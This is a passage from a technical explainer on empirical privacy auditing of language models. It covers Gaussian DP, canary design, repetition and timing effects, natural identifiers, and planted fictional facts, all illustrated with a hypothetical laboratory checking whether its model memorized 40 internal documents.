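Some auditors report leakage as μ (mu), the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, use it to measure memorization even in models trained without any privacy protection. A training procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if detecting one record's presence is at least as hard as telling whether a number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. An auditor can estimate μ from the two detection rates:

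μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. In the laboratory's example, 20% corresponds to −0.84 and 1% to −2.33, so μ is about 1.5.

If the scores of members and non-members both follow normal curves with the same spread, μ is the same at every threshold. The earlier memo example had such curves, two standard deviations apart. One threshold gave a TPR of 58% and an FPR of 3.6%, and a stricter one gave 14% and 0.1%. Both thresholds give a μ of 2, but the lower bound on ε rises from 2.8 to 4.9.

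Mitchell and colleagues used 3,000 planted and 3,000 withheld canaries, and took the largest μ over all thresholds that left at least 30 canaries on each side. They added 0.5 to each count so that perfect separation gives a μ of 7.17 instead of infinity. Because they took the largest value, even a model that memorized nothing will tend to score slightly above zero, so the estimate needs the confidence interval they report with it.

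Converting μ to ε requires a choice of δ. At a δ of 10⁻⁵, a μ of 1 is equivalent to an ε of 4.38, and the laboratory's μ of 1.5 is equivalent to an ε of about 7. The detection rates alone gave a point estimate for ε of only 3.0. The estimate of 7 assumes that the scores remain normally distributed at thresholds so strict that the auditor has no data there, much as a fitted curve can give an exposure higher than the decoys support.

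*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect canary scores to be normally distributed under DP-SGD. At each training step, the auditor measures how far the noisy update moves the model in the direction that training on the canary would move it. The canary's score is the scaled sum of these measurements. Every step adds fresh noise, and some steps also add the canary's own effect, so over many steps the sum approaches a normal distribution. The auditor fits one normal curve to the scores of the included canaries and another to those of the excluded ones, then reports the smallest ε consistent with the uncertainty in both fits.

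For an image classifier with a proved ε of 8, this method established about 6.7. In the same comparison, the method of Steinke and colleagues established about 3.3, and a later one-run method about 4.7. The improvement depends on two assumptions. The first is that the rest of the training data has no effect in the canary's direction, and Agrawal and colleagues found experimental support for this. The second is that the canary's effect always reaches the clipping limit, which artificial canaries guarantee. The auditor also needs every noisy update from training, which the laboratory could save but an outsider would not have.

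### Identifiers already in the data

All these audits require someone to plant canaries before training. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) proposes using random strings already in the training data instead. Software produces many such strings, including cryptocurrency account addresses and the hashes that identify versions of code. Rossi and colleagues found 30,637 of them in the Pile.

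Because the format of a hash is public, an auditor can generate as many alternatives as needed. The auditor substitutes each alternative for the real hash, keeps the surrounding text the same, and checks where the real hash ranks. This is the rank test with a known false positive rate, but it uses a hash already in the text instead of an identifier drawn for the audit.

To audit differential privacy, the auditor tries to pick the real identifier out of c candidates. If δ is zero, the probability of picking correctly is at most

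e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε)

With two candidates, this limit is the same as in the one-run audit. Using more candidates makes large values of ε easier to tell apart. With two, increasing ε from 4 to 5 raises the limit from 98.2% to 99.3%, a difference that is hard to detect with a few hundred identifiers. With 32, the same increase raises the limit from 64% to 83%.

Rossi and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning Pythia models on 197 identifiers from a part of the Pile that the models had not trained on. They knew of no open model whose pretraining was private, so they did not audit one. The table shows the average lower bounds for the one-billion-parameter model.

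| Proved ε | 2 candidates | 8 candidates | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 2.18 |
| No finite limit | 0.98 | 2.33 | 3.78 |

Natural identifiers can also supply the comparison texts that dataset inference needs. Rossi and colleagues used 100 identifiers from each collection and 127 alternatives for each identifier. They detected every tested collection that was in the training data of three Pythia models and one OLMo model, with all p-values below 0.004. None of the seven tests on held-out data gave a p-value below 0.01. The alternatives have to match the real format exactly, because even the wrong mix of uppercase and lowercase letters produced false positives.

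The laboratory could try this on its 40 documents even though it never put identifiers in them, because code files and experiment logs often contain hashes or random run numbers. A prose memo may have none. People also copy hashes into logs, bug reports and messages, so a high rank could mean only that the model trained on one of those copies, which might not mention the technique.

Some documents without hashes still contain values that could have been different. Rossi and colleagues changed the starting numbers in school mathematics problems and recalculated everything that depended on them. After they fine-tuned a model on 100 of the original problems, the test distinguished these from the altered versions with a p-value of about 2 in a million. Measured results in a laboratory's notes would be harder to use, because nobody drew them from a known distribution.

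### Lower bounds from audits, upper bounds from proofs

A mathematical proof gives an upper bound on ε, and an audit gives a lower bound. If the audit's bound is higher than the proof's, the proof or the code has an error, unless the audit's bound is one of the few that are too high by chance. If the audit's bound is lower, the true ε could be anywhere between the two.

The gap can be very large. Carlini and colleagues trained their small character-level model on the Penn Treebank with one nine-digit canary, using DP-SGD with different amounts of noise. Every model in this table except the one in the last row was trained with clipping and noise.

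| Proved ε | Loss on new text | Estimated exposure in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| 200 million | 1.32 | 3.2 |
| 1 billion | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| No guarantee | 1.17 | 31.0 |

An ε of a billion provides no meaningful privacy guarantee, yet the six private models have an average exposure of only 2.2 bits, compared with 1.44 bits for numbers absent from the training data. If the six results were independent, numbers absent from the training data would average at least 2.2 bits about one time in ten.

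One explanation is that the proven bound is loose. The proof has to cover the worst possible record and an attacker who sees every intermediate model, while this test used one ordinary canary and only the finished model. Carlini and colleagues favour this explanation, and note that improved proofs have lowered the calculated ε by orders of magnitude without changing the training.

The other reading is that the attack was weak. A single canary with an exposure of E bits can establish, with 95% confidence, only that

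ε ≥ E · ln 2 − 3.0

For an exposure of 3.2 bits, the right-hand side is negative, so the test gives no useful lower bound on ε. Even a canary that ranked first among a billion candidates would show only that ε is at least 17.7. The experiment therefore could not have shown whether the true ε was closer to 89 or to a billion.

Both explanations probably apply. Agrawal and colleagues got a lower bound about twice that of an earlier method for the same guarantee, so much of the gap in that case came from the audit. The last row of the table of natural identifiers also suggests that audits can miss privacy loss, because the audit reported only 3.78 for training that had no finite guarantee. Steinke and colleagues found that an auditor who saw only the finished image classifier got a much smaller lower bound when they added more ordinary training data. They could not tell whether the theory was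 loose in that setting or the attack was weak.

The noise in Carlini and colleagues' experiment was too small to have hidden much, so it doesn't explain the low exposures. Clipping is a likely explanation, since it stops a single odd record from having a large effect. Poorer learning is less likely, because a model trained without privacy protection by a simpler method had a much worse loss, 1.86, but an exposure of 9.5.

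The laboratory could therefore easily reduce memorization of rare strings by clipping with almost no noise. But it would then have to rely only on its tests, and a better attack could find memorization that those tests missed.

### Secrets shared by many records

A guarantee for one record weakens quickly when the same secret appears in several. Suppose a guarantee has an ε of 1 and a δ of 10⁻⁸. Removing one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e, plus δ. Removing a second applies the same bound again, for a factor of e² and an addition of δ(1 + e). For a group of k records, the guarantee becomes

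ε_group = kε

δ_group = δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

Ramaswamy and colleagues give an example for Gboard, where the protected unit is a user. A guarantee of (1, 10⁻⁸) for one user becomes (16, 0.53) for a group of sixteen. The δ of 0.53 appears to come from a simpler formula that treats every term in the sum as equal to the largest. The exact sum is about 0.05, but the guarantee is still weak, because an ε of 16 allows the group's data to multiply an outcome's probability by nearly 9 million, even before δ is added. An outcome with a one-in-ten-million chance without the group's data could have a chance of over 90% with it.

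Actual leakage may be much lower, but it is a real concern, since the model in the Gboard production test memorized most of the canaries that sixteen devices shared.

For the laboratory's 40 documents, a per-document ε of 1 becomes a group ε of 40, and the group δ exceeds 1, so the guarantee provides no protection. A group ε of 2 would require a per-document ε of 0.05, and therefore far more noise. An ordinary per-document guarantee therefore gives little protection to a technique described in dozens of documents.

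The laboratory also has to know how many documents are in the group. If the filter missed a meeting note and two code files that contain the technique, the group has 43 documents, and a guarantee calculated for 40 would not cover all of them.

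## How canary design, repetition and timing change the result

An auditor who plants canaries must choose their content, how often and when they appear in training, and which tokens to score afterwards. In recent experiments, some of these choices alone raised exposure from the level of an unplanted value to the highest score the test allowed. Two correctly run canary tests can therefore give opposite results about whether a model leaks its training data.

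### Choosing a secret the model will retain

Model developers have usually planted random tokens as canaries. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* that this understates leakage. People who extract real training text find whatever the model retained best, which is often something other than random tokens.

Their canaries had an ordinary opening passage followed by a very short secret. They compared five kinds of secret:

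- a random token
- one of the rarest tokens in the fine-tuning data
- a pair of tokens that seldom occur together
- the token that the model considered least likely after the opening passage
- a new token, added to the model's vocabulary for the test

They fine-tuned ten models on a collection of conversations in which each planted canary appeared about once, then applied a simple loss threshold. The table shows the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate for two of the models.

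| Secret | Qwen2.5-0.5B, loss on the secret only | Qwen2.5-0.5B, loss on the whole text | Llama-3.2-1B, loss on the secret only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | 4.2% | 0.8% | 44.2% |
| Rare token | 15.0% | 8.0% | 49.6% |
| Unlikely pair | 19.2% | 10.0% | 52.4% |
| Least likely token | 7.2% | 1.8% | 39.2% |
| New token | 49.6% | 13.2% | 28.2% |

No single canary design was best for every model. New tokens work well on the Qwen model because each token in the vocabulary has its own row of parameters. If a new token occurs in only one canary, no other text teaches the model to predict it, so a rise in its probability is clear evidence that the model trained on that canary. On the Llama model, however, new tokens did worse than random ones. Raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter change, from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ increased the detection rate for new tokens from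 28.2% to 54.6%, but made predictions on ordinary text slightly worse.

Detection fell sharply when the loss covered the opening passage as well as the secret. The model then also trained on the passage, and the test added the passage's loss to the score, so either change could have caused the drop. Panda and colleagues attribute a similar drop in their privacy audits to the noisier score, which an auditor could avoid by scoring only the secret.

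Those audits applied the one-run method of Steinke and colleagues to the smallest GPT-2 model, trained on two datasets with a proved ε of 4. With new tokens, the best lower bound on ε was 1.01 at 99% confidence, while random tokens gave 0. The auditor made only 100 guesses, so even a perfect score would have given a lower bound of no more than 2.99. Each canary also appeared about 100 times, and in a run where each appeared about once, the bound was 0 even with new tokens.

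Tokens that are new to the model are a fair test of a privacy proof, because the proof covers every possible record, however strange. They reveal less about the hypothetical laboratory's memos, which contain no such tokens.

### Canaries that leak through generated text

Some organisations fine-tune a model on private records, have it write artificial records, and share only the artificial ones. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested whether the artificial records still reveal the private ones. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on three datasets, including movie reviews and news articles, and had it write an artificial version of each dataset. Their best test counted pairs of adjacent words in the artificial text and used the counts to estimate how likely each canary was.

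With ordinary movie reviews as canaries, a membership test that used only text generated by the model reached an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.91 for a test that could query the model. Artificial canaries had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the generated text as from the model itself.

The two tests also worked best with different canaries. The less predictable a canary was, the more easily Meeus and colleagues could detect it by querying the model. But the most unpredictable canaries left almost no trace in the generated text, probably because a model asked for a movie review rarely writes anything like them.

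Meeus and colleagues built canaries with an ordinary opening, which resembles text the model often writes, and an unlikely ending, which gives the model something distinctive to memorize. They kept the average surprise at about 5 bits per token and varied the length of the opening. For movie reviews, the best length raised the AUC from 0.673 to 0.760. For news, the best length raised it only from 0.692 to 0.716, and a shorter opening lowered it to 0.646.

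They also report that training with differential privacy at an ε of 8 reduced detection to chance. This is limited evidence of how well differential privacy protects against leakage, because they used canaries without the ordinary opening. Those canaries had reached AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.65 without it, so there was little leakage to remove.

Mitchell and colleagues at Google had a language model write the canaries at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 2, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%.

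The model was prompted to write a realistic internal email from an American energy company around 2000, to resemble the Enron emails used for fine-tuning. At temperature 0.8, it wrote a plausible message about a delayed propane delivery. At 2, an email began normally but broke down into fragments. At 3, the email was nearly nonsense from the subject line on. Writing such canaries requires no access to the private emails, and auditors can read the canaries freely.

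Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. High-temperature canaries were the easiest to detect by membership inference. Canaries generated at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.5 were the easiest to reconstruct, because the model has to generate their endings and plausible text is easier for it to generate.

The best temperature also depended on how much the model could learn. In tests on the smaller Gemma 3 1B, it was between 0.8 and 1 with very few added parameters, and 2 with sixteen times as many. Random tokens were hard to detect with LoRA but easy to detect after training all the model's parameters. This is probably because a small set of added parameters can store a variation on text the model already predicts fairly well, but not entirely arbitrary text.

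To test for leakage through generated text, the researchers had the fine-tuned 12B model write 100,000 emails, trained a second copy of Gemma 3 12B on those emails, and tested that copy for the original canaries. The table gives μ, which measures the separation between planted and withheld canaries, and the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Canary | μ, 3 repetitions | μ, 10 repetitions | True positive rate, 10 repetitions |
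|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.8 | 0.70 | 1.87 | 17.2% |
| Temperature 2 | 0.36 | 2.50 | 32.7% |
| Temperature 3 | 0.26 | 2.52 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary opening, unlikely ending | 0.39 | 2.04 | 17.2% |
| Real emails | not tested | 1.45 | 12.3% |
| Random tokens | not tested | 0.61 | 2.4% |

Counting word pairs, as Meeus and colleagues did, gave a μ of only 0.16 for the canaries written at a temperature of 2. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a canary slightly shifts word choice across the whole set of generated emails, and that training a second model combines these small shifts. Unpredictable canaries therefore seemed to leave little trace in generated text partly because the earlier test was limited. The 3,000 canaries, each repeated ten times, replaced 6.4% of the training emails, a much larger share than most real secrets would take up.

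The laboratory faces the same risk if it trains another model on text generated by its research model. Even if it removes outputs that quote the 40 documents, the second model could still learn something about those documents.

Mitchell and colleagues also trained the 1B model with clipping and so little noise that the proved guarantee was meaningless. Only the high-temperature canaries showed leakage that the researchers considered concerning. An auditor using any other canary design could have concluded that this small amount of noise was enough.

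### When the input already contains the secret

Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI found that the same secret can appear safe or exposed depending on what else is in the training example. They fine-tuned the open model GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions by topic. Each of 64 canaries added a made-up customer name and a four-digit reference to a question. The target response always contained the topic, name and reference, while the input either showed the reference or replaced it with the word "redacted". The researchers hid the reference in every test of memorization.

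When the reference was visible in the training input, median exposure was 1.18 after 64 appearances, barely above the 0.98 of a model trained without canaries. When the reference was hidden, median exposure was 3.95 after four appearances and 8.90 after eight, and it reached the maximum of 13.29 by 16.

The models trained on visible references had learned to copy. When the researchers put a different reference in the input, the model reproduced the new one every time. The result was the same for Qwen3-14B on financial questions, where its median exposure was only 0.87 after each visible reference had appeared 512 times.

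This may be because a pretrained model can usually copy a number from its input, so its training loss on a visible reference is already low and training has little to correct. If the reference is hidden, the model can reduce the loss only by associating the digits with the name and the question. In another experiment, two Qwen3 models copied all 256 test codes correctly before fine-tuning. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that a model that had not yet learned to copy might memorize visible codes too, but they did not test this.

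They also tried inputs that disguised the code. One disguise keeps the first digit, replaces each later digit with the last digit of its sum with the digit before it, and writes the results as fruit. The code 2893 becomes 2, 0, 7, 2, or "cherry apple kiwi cherry". Disguised codes generally produced exposure between the two extremes. In a vision-language model that saw each code four times in a screenshot, the medians were:

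| Code in the training screenshot | Median exposure in bits |
|---|---|
| Visible | 1.2 |
| One fruit for each character | 1.7 |
| Binary digits | 6.2 |
| Fruit for sums of neighbouring characters | 6.9 |
| Hidden | 14.3 |

A model that can't easily recover the code from the disguise may rely more on the rest of the example. But the disguises ranked differently across models, and Schwarzschild and colleagues do not claim to have isolated difficulty as the cause.

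A model trained on disguised codes can retain information about them even when their exposure is low. After 64 appearances, two Qwen3 models produced all 64 training codes when given the disguised versions, and none when the input hid those versions. The models had learned only part of the decoding rule, since they got the first digit of most new codes right but recovered none of the 256 new codes from binary and only four or five from fruit. Much of what they retained was probably an association between each disguise and its code, which a test that hides the disguise would miss.

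The laboratory could make this mistake if its notes always gave a secret setting next to a project's code name. A prompt without the code name might not retrieve the setting, but a colleague who knew the name could.

### Repetition and timing

The number of times a canary must appear before a model fully memorizes it varies widely. In the experiments with hidden codes, median exposure reached its maximum by 16 appearances for GPT-OSS-20B and by 32 for Qwen3-14B. Among the vision-language models, two needed four appearances and another needed 16. Tasks and learning rates differed too, so model size alone doesn't explain the variation. An auditor can't take a safe number of repetitions from one model and apply it to another.

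Timing can matter as much as repetition. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on each canary eight times, all in the first, middle or last fifth of training. They compared a constant learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ with cosine decay, a common schedule in which the rate falls along a smooth curve, here from 5 × 10⁻⁶. The last column below is calculated on the assumption that the curve ends at zero.

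| Placement | Median exposure, constant rate | Median exposure, cosine decay | Average rate under cosine decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.68 | 8.76 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 | 0.16 × 10⁻⁶ |

Under cosine decay, each training step barely changes the model in the last fifth of training. The average learning rate there is about one thirtieth of the rate in the first fifth, which probably explains why canaries inserted that late left almost no trace. In the middle fifth, both schedules have the same average learning rate, and the two exposures are close. Schwarzschild and colleagues caution that the comparison does not isolate the shape of the schedule, because the peak rates and some technical details also differed.

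With a constant learning rate, later training can overwrite what the model learned from early canaries, but this forgetting doesn't fully explain the effect of timing. In an experiment with vision-language models, the researchers also measured each canary 16 to 23 updates after its last appearance, so early canaries had no extra time to fade. Later canaries still had higher exposure under the constant rate and lower exposure under cosine decay. One possible reason for the rise under the constant rate is that the model had already trained on many other canaries before it saw the later ones.

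When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained on each canary twice under cosine learning-rate decay, exposure was higher if the two appearances were 125 updates apart than if they were 16 apart. The longer gap put the first appearance at a higher learning rate, which may account for some of the difference.

Suppose the laboratory uses cosine decay and adds its canaries near the end of fine-tuning, while the memos its filter missed appeared near the beginning. The canaries could then have an exposure close to 1 even if the model had retained much of the memos' text.

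### Other canaries in the data

A canary's exposure can rise when other canaries are repeated more often, even if its own repetition count stays the same. In the banking experiment, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.95 when all 64 canaries appeared four times. When the other canaries appeared 16, 32 or 64 times, their median rose to the maximum of 13.29. For the financial questions, it rose from 1.07 to 13.29.

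These comparisons also changed the share of canaries in the training data. The banking runs contained 256 canary examples in the first case and 1,856 in the second, and the additional examples replaced ordinary questions. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore do not claim that the canaries directly affected one another.

Another experiment kept the number of examples fixed. Qwen3-4B trained on 64 canaries that each appeared eight times, the last about 95% of the way through training. A second group of 64 also appeared eight times each, last appearing near either the 90% or the 99% mark. Exposure was higher for 86% of the first group when the second group ended near 90% rather than 99%, with a median increase of 4.77 bits. Without the second group, the first group's median exposure was between the medians for those two placements.

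The model might have learned from the earlier group that a code in this position depends on the sender's name, which would make later pairs easier to learn. Training on the later group might also have overwritten the earlier group's codes. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and both could be true.

Familiarity with the canary format alone doesn't seem to raise exposure. In a single run, the researchers replaced the second group's 512 appearances with 512 different canaries that appeared once each. The first group's median exposure was 1.16, compared with 1.91 without additional canaries and 7.21 with the repeated group placed earlier. The model may need to see some pairs repeatedly to learn that memorizing them is useful, but one run is too little to establish this.

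Auditors like to plant many canaries because larger samples give narrower confidence intervals. These results show that adding canaries can also change what the auditor is trying to measure.

### Which tokens to score

After training, an auditor can still get the wrong answer by averaging the loss over the wrong tokens. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (Fan, Zhuang and Li, 2026), presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, gives three examples. The researchers trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on canaries, fine-tuned it further on data without them, and checked whether its memory of the canaries had changed.

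Each text canary had a ten-token introduction, a one-token label and then a 13-token secret. The main test averaged the loss over the first 20 tokens, so it included only nine tokens of the secret. The table compares this average with the loss on the whole secret and with the share of canaries that the model reproduced exactly when it always chose the most likely token.

| Further training | Change in loss, first 20 tokens | Change in loss, whole secret | Canaries reproduced |
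|---|---|---|---|
| Locating items on a screen | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 100% before, 88% after |
| Refusing harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 100% before and after |
| Locating items on a screen, after weak memorization | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | 0% before and after |

In the first case, the 20-token average showed no change, even though the model now failed to reproduce some canaries. Nearly all the damage was to the last token of the secret, which the average excluded. The model still retained nearly all the secrets, producing 58 of 60 when given up to 16 attempts at each canary.

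After training on refusals, the model still reproduced every secret. An increase in the average made the model's memory look weaker, but about 99% of that increase came from the introduction.

The last case used image canaries with a similar layout, which the model had seen too few times to reproduce. The average loss fell, as it would if the model had memorized them better, but the loss on the whole secret rose. The model may only have become better at predicting the general format of such codes. Fan and colleagues say that comparing the real secrets with decoys could show whether this is what happened, but they did not make that comparison for this case.

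They chose these examples after seeing the results of 34 combinations of model and training data, so the examples don't show how often such disagreements occur. They recommend reporting the loss on the full secret, the contribution of each part of the text, and exact recovery over at least four attempts. They also recommend using decoys before claiming that a change is specific to the secret.

Ranking and generation can also give very different results. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that after each hidden code had appeared 16 times, Qwen2.5-VL-32B ranked the right code first in 199 of 216 cases but generated it in only 73. Testing only generation would have missed most of the cases that ranking detected.

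### Matching canaries to the real documents

A useful canary for the laboratory would resemble a document that its filter might have missed, such as a memo, code file or meeting note in the laboratory's usual style, with a randomly drawn experiment number or setting in place of a real one. A separate set of canaries, designed to be easy to detect, would show the most that the training procedure can leak. Neither set would contain the technique itself.

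The canaries also need to enter training in the same way as the documents. If the laboratory trains on its notes as plain text, the loss covers every token. The model will then find a random setting hard to predict at its first mention in a note, but can copy it at the second. If the laboratory puts a note in the input and trains only on a response, the canary should use the same format, and the auditor should test it with the setting visible, hidden and replaced by another value.

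To repeat a canary as often as the secret it stands in for, an auditor has to count every document that contains the secret and every pass over the data. If the filter missed three documents and fine-tuning makes three passes, the model sees the technique nine times, in three different wordings. Putting the same random setting in three differently worded documents and training on each three times would match this much better than using nine identical copies of one canary.

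To match the timing, the laboratory has to record each document's position in the training order and the learning rate at that point. If it trains on files in date order, the canaries should be placed among files from the same months as the 40 documents. Shuffling would spread the canaries and documents across the run, but if each appears only a few times, chance could still put most of those appearances early or late.

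The surrounding data is the hardest feature to match. In the banking experiment, 64 canaries with 16 appearances each made up about a tenth of the training examples, while the laboratory's missed documents would be a tiny share of its notes. Those documents would also be mixed with many harmless notes on related subjects. Such notes might make the technique easier to retain, as the earlier group of canaries did, or might partly overwrite it. The experiments with random codes don't show which is more likely.

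Testing every combination of three settings for each of these five features would take 243 fine-tuning runs. The laboratory could save compute by testing several kinds of canary in one run, but each kind would then be part of the surrounding data for the others. It would have to choose the few combinations that best match the most likely failures of its filter.

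## Testing for a technique instead of a string

A canary tests only whether the model retained a random setting, even if it matches the laboratory's missed memos in format, dose and timing. Such a setting has one correct form, and nobody can work it out from other information. Knowing it helps a model predict only copies of it. By contrast, colleagues can explain a technique in many ways, and someone who knows the public literature may be able to guess part of it. Learning the technique can also help a model predict related text, such as code that implements it or reports on experiments that used it.

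A string test may overstate how well the model retains a rare detail. Auditors often choose distinctive secrets and plant many canaries together, and either choice can raise exposure. Suppose canary tests show that the model memorizes random numbers after a few appearances, and a memo left in the training data mentions once that the technique works best with a buffer of 37 examples. Nothing in the memo makes the number 37 stand out, so the model may retain it much less well than the canaries.

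For the technique's central idea, however, an auditor is more likely to underestimate what the model learned. Suppose 30 notes allude to the idea, each in different words. No sentence occurs twice, so the auditor might compare the notes with canaries that appear once, which may leave no measurable trace. But all 30 notes can push the model towards the same idea, and so can any code or results that the idea makes easier to predict. Public knowledge partly offsets this, because a model has less to learn from an idea it can already guess. Schwarzschild and colleagues saw a simple version of this effect when models barely memorized codes that they could copy from their input.

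### Fictional facts in pretraining

To test how models learn ideas, researchers have planted invented facts in training data instead of random strings. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, used passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars. They resumed pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, on its usual data and added each passage in one of three ways: ten times in the same words, ten times with a different paraphrase each time, or only once. They spaced the repeated additions 100 training steps apart, then continued training without the passages.

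The test of learning used 1,800 unfinished sentences and measured the probability that the model gave to each missing phrase. Some sentences came word for word from a passage, some reworded it, and others required the model to combine information from several sentences in the passage.

The probability of the correct phrase jumped soon after each appearance and then declined. It rose most for the original sentences, less for the reworded ones, and least for those that combined information. When the model trained on paraphrases, the gap between original and reworded sentences almost disappeared. Identical copies produced larger gains at first, even on reworded sentences, but the model forgot them faster. By the end of the experiment, the gains from copies and paraphrases were similar.

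The share of the gain that remained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps since the last appearance. Midway through pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model forgot more slowly after paraphrases than after identical copies. For reworded sentences, the slope was 0.23 after paraphrases and 0.25 after copies. For sentences that combined information, the slopes were 0.15 and 0.20. This advantage did not hold late in pretraining, when the slopes for reworded sentences were equal and the model forgot combined information slightly faster after paraphrases.

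These results suggest that ten differently worded notes can teach a fact about as well as ten copies of one note, at least in the long run. A dose of 1 for the matching canary would therefore be far too small. However, the experiment measured changes in probability, which might be too small for the model to state the fact when asked. The facts were also unrelated to the rest of the training data, so the experiment could not show how much more a model learns from an idea that helps it predict other text.

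The spacing between the notes may matter too. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, the model learned more from each appearance but forgot faster. They estimated that with the larger batch, the model would take dozens of times as many training tokens to lose the whole gain. They suggest that a model never learns a fact whose appearances are too far apart. Fine-tuning often uses small batches, so a model might retain little from a few notes spread over a long run, but could learn the technique from the same notes placed close together.

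### Near-copies and paraphrases

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much an altered copy of a text adds to a model's memory of the original. They planted 100-token canaries together with altered copies, trained four small open models further on this data, and ran a membership test on the original canaries. They then found how many exact copies would have produced the same AUC. For example, if ten altered copies have the same effect as six exact ones, each altered copy counts as 0.6 of an exact copy. The table gives their results for GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion parameters.

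| Alteration | Value of one altered copy |
|---|---|
| A random token inserted between blocks of 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| 10% of tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10% of tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 15% of tokens replaced with random ones | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Copies of a text with 15% of their tokens replaced at random added more to memorization than paraphrases did, even though the replacements badly distorted the text's meaning and the paraphrases preserved it. Paraphrases that shared more four-token sequences with the original also added more. Shilov and colleagues conclude that memorization depends mainly on shared tokens and only slightly on shared meaning, though they caution that larger models trained from scratch may behave differently.

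That conclusion applies to memory of the wording. The membership test scored only the original canary, so it could not detect whether the model had learned what the paraphrases had in common. Chang and colleagues tested reworded sentences and found that models learn facts from paraphrases. A test that scores one wording can therefore miss much of what a model has learned from a set of paraphrases.

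If each paraphrase counts as 0.13 to 0.34 of a copy, 40 paraphrases of one passage affect the model's memory of its exact wording roughly as much as 5 to 14 copies would. The laboratory's 40 documents probably share less wording than such paraphrases do, since their writers were not working from a common text. Although all 40 explain the same technique, a test of any one document's wording would then show even less memorization.

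### Scoring a planted fact

An auditor can score a planted fact much like a random string, by comparing it with altered versions. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, did this to help publishers prove that a developer had trained on their pages. Their main example was Heritage Pie, an invented Argentine dish made with pheasant, okra and papaya. A language model listed plausible values for the country and each of the three ingredients, and the researchers picked one at random from each list. Another language model then wrote many different documents about the pie.

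After training, they compared the model's loss on a statement of the real attributes with its losses on 1,000 statements with other attributes:

z = (loss on the planted fact − mean loss on the others) / standard deviation of the others

A z of −1.7 or lower would occur by chance about 5% of the time. In models of 160 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, z passed this threshold for every document length once there were at least 256 documents, which made up less than 0.1% of the data. Greater variety in the documents' style weakened the signal, but by less as the number of documents grew. Facts with more attributes gave a stronger signal.

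Cui and colleagues also continued the pretraining of OLMo-7B on 100 million tokens of ordinary text and 1,000 documents about the pie. The z-score was −5.4, and still −4.6 after fine-tuning on trivia questions. The model gave the right attribute 76.5% of the time on average when asked about the pie, compared with 2% for a random guess from a list of 50. It had therefore learned the fact well enough to answer questions about it, which is closer to what the laboratory wants to know than whether the model has a low loss on a particular sentence.

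The experiment used far more documents than the laboratory's filter is likely to have missed. With fewer than 256 documents, the results also varied a lot between subjects. The attributes of the pie didn't help the model predict anything else, either. Interpreting a z-score as low as −5.4 requires assuming that the normal curve holds well beyond the range that 1,000 comparison statements could confirm. Ranking the planted statement among the others would avoid this assumption, but with 1,000 alternatives the p-value could not go below about 0.001.

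In *SIGIL*, Weinberg (2026) proposes "semantic" canaries, which add a plausible but distinctive claim to a document. One example is the claim that experts regard "lattice-based attribution" as the gold standard in their field. Weinberg reports that a test with a 5% false positive rate detected 52.2% of models trained on such canaries, with an AUC of 0.883. For canaries hidden in code comments, the detection rate was 59.1% and the AUC was 0.903. When an adversary paraphrased all the text, the overall detection rate was still 50.0%.

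These figures come from a simulation, not a trained language model. In each of the 36,000 trials, a program drew 30 scores from a normal distribution and shifted the mean if the imaginary model had trained on the canaries. Weinberg set the size of the shift in advance, using a formula with a separate constant for each kind of canary. The simulation therefore assumed that semantic canaries leave a trace rather than testing whether they do. It also assumed that planted claims and comparison claims would have the same average score in a model that had not trained on the canaries. A real auditor would have to find comparison claims as plausible as the planted ones.

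### An illustration with 1,024 variants

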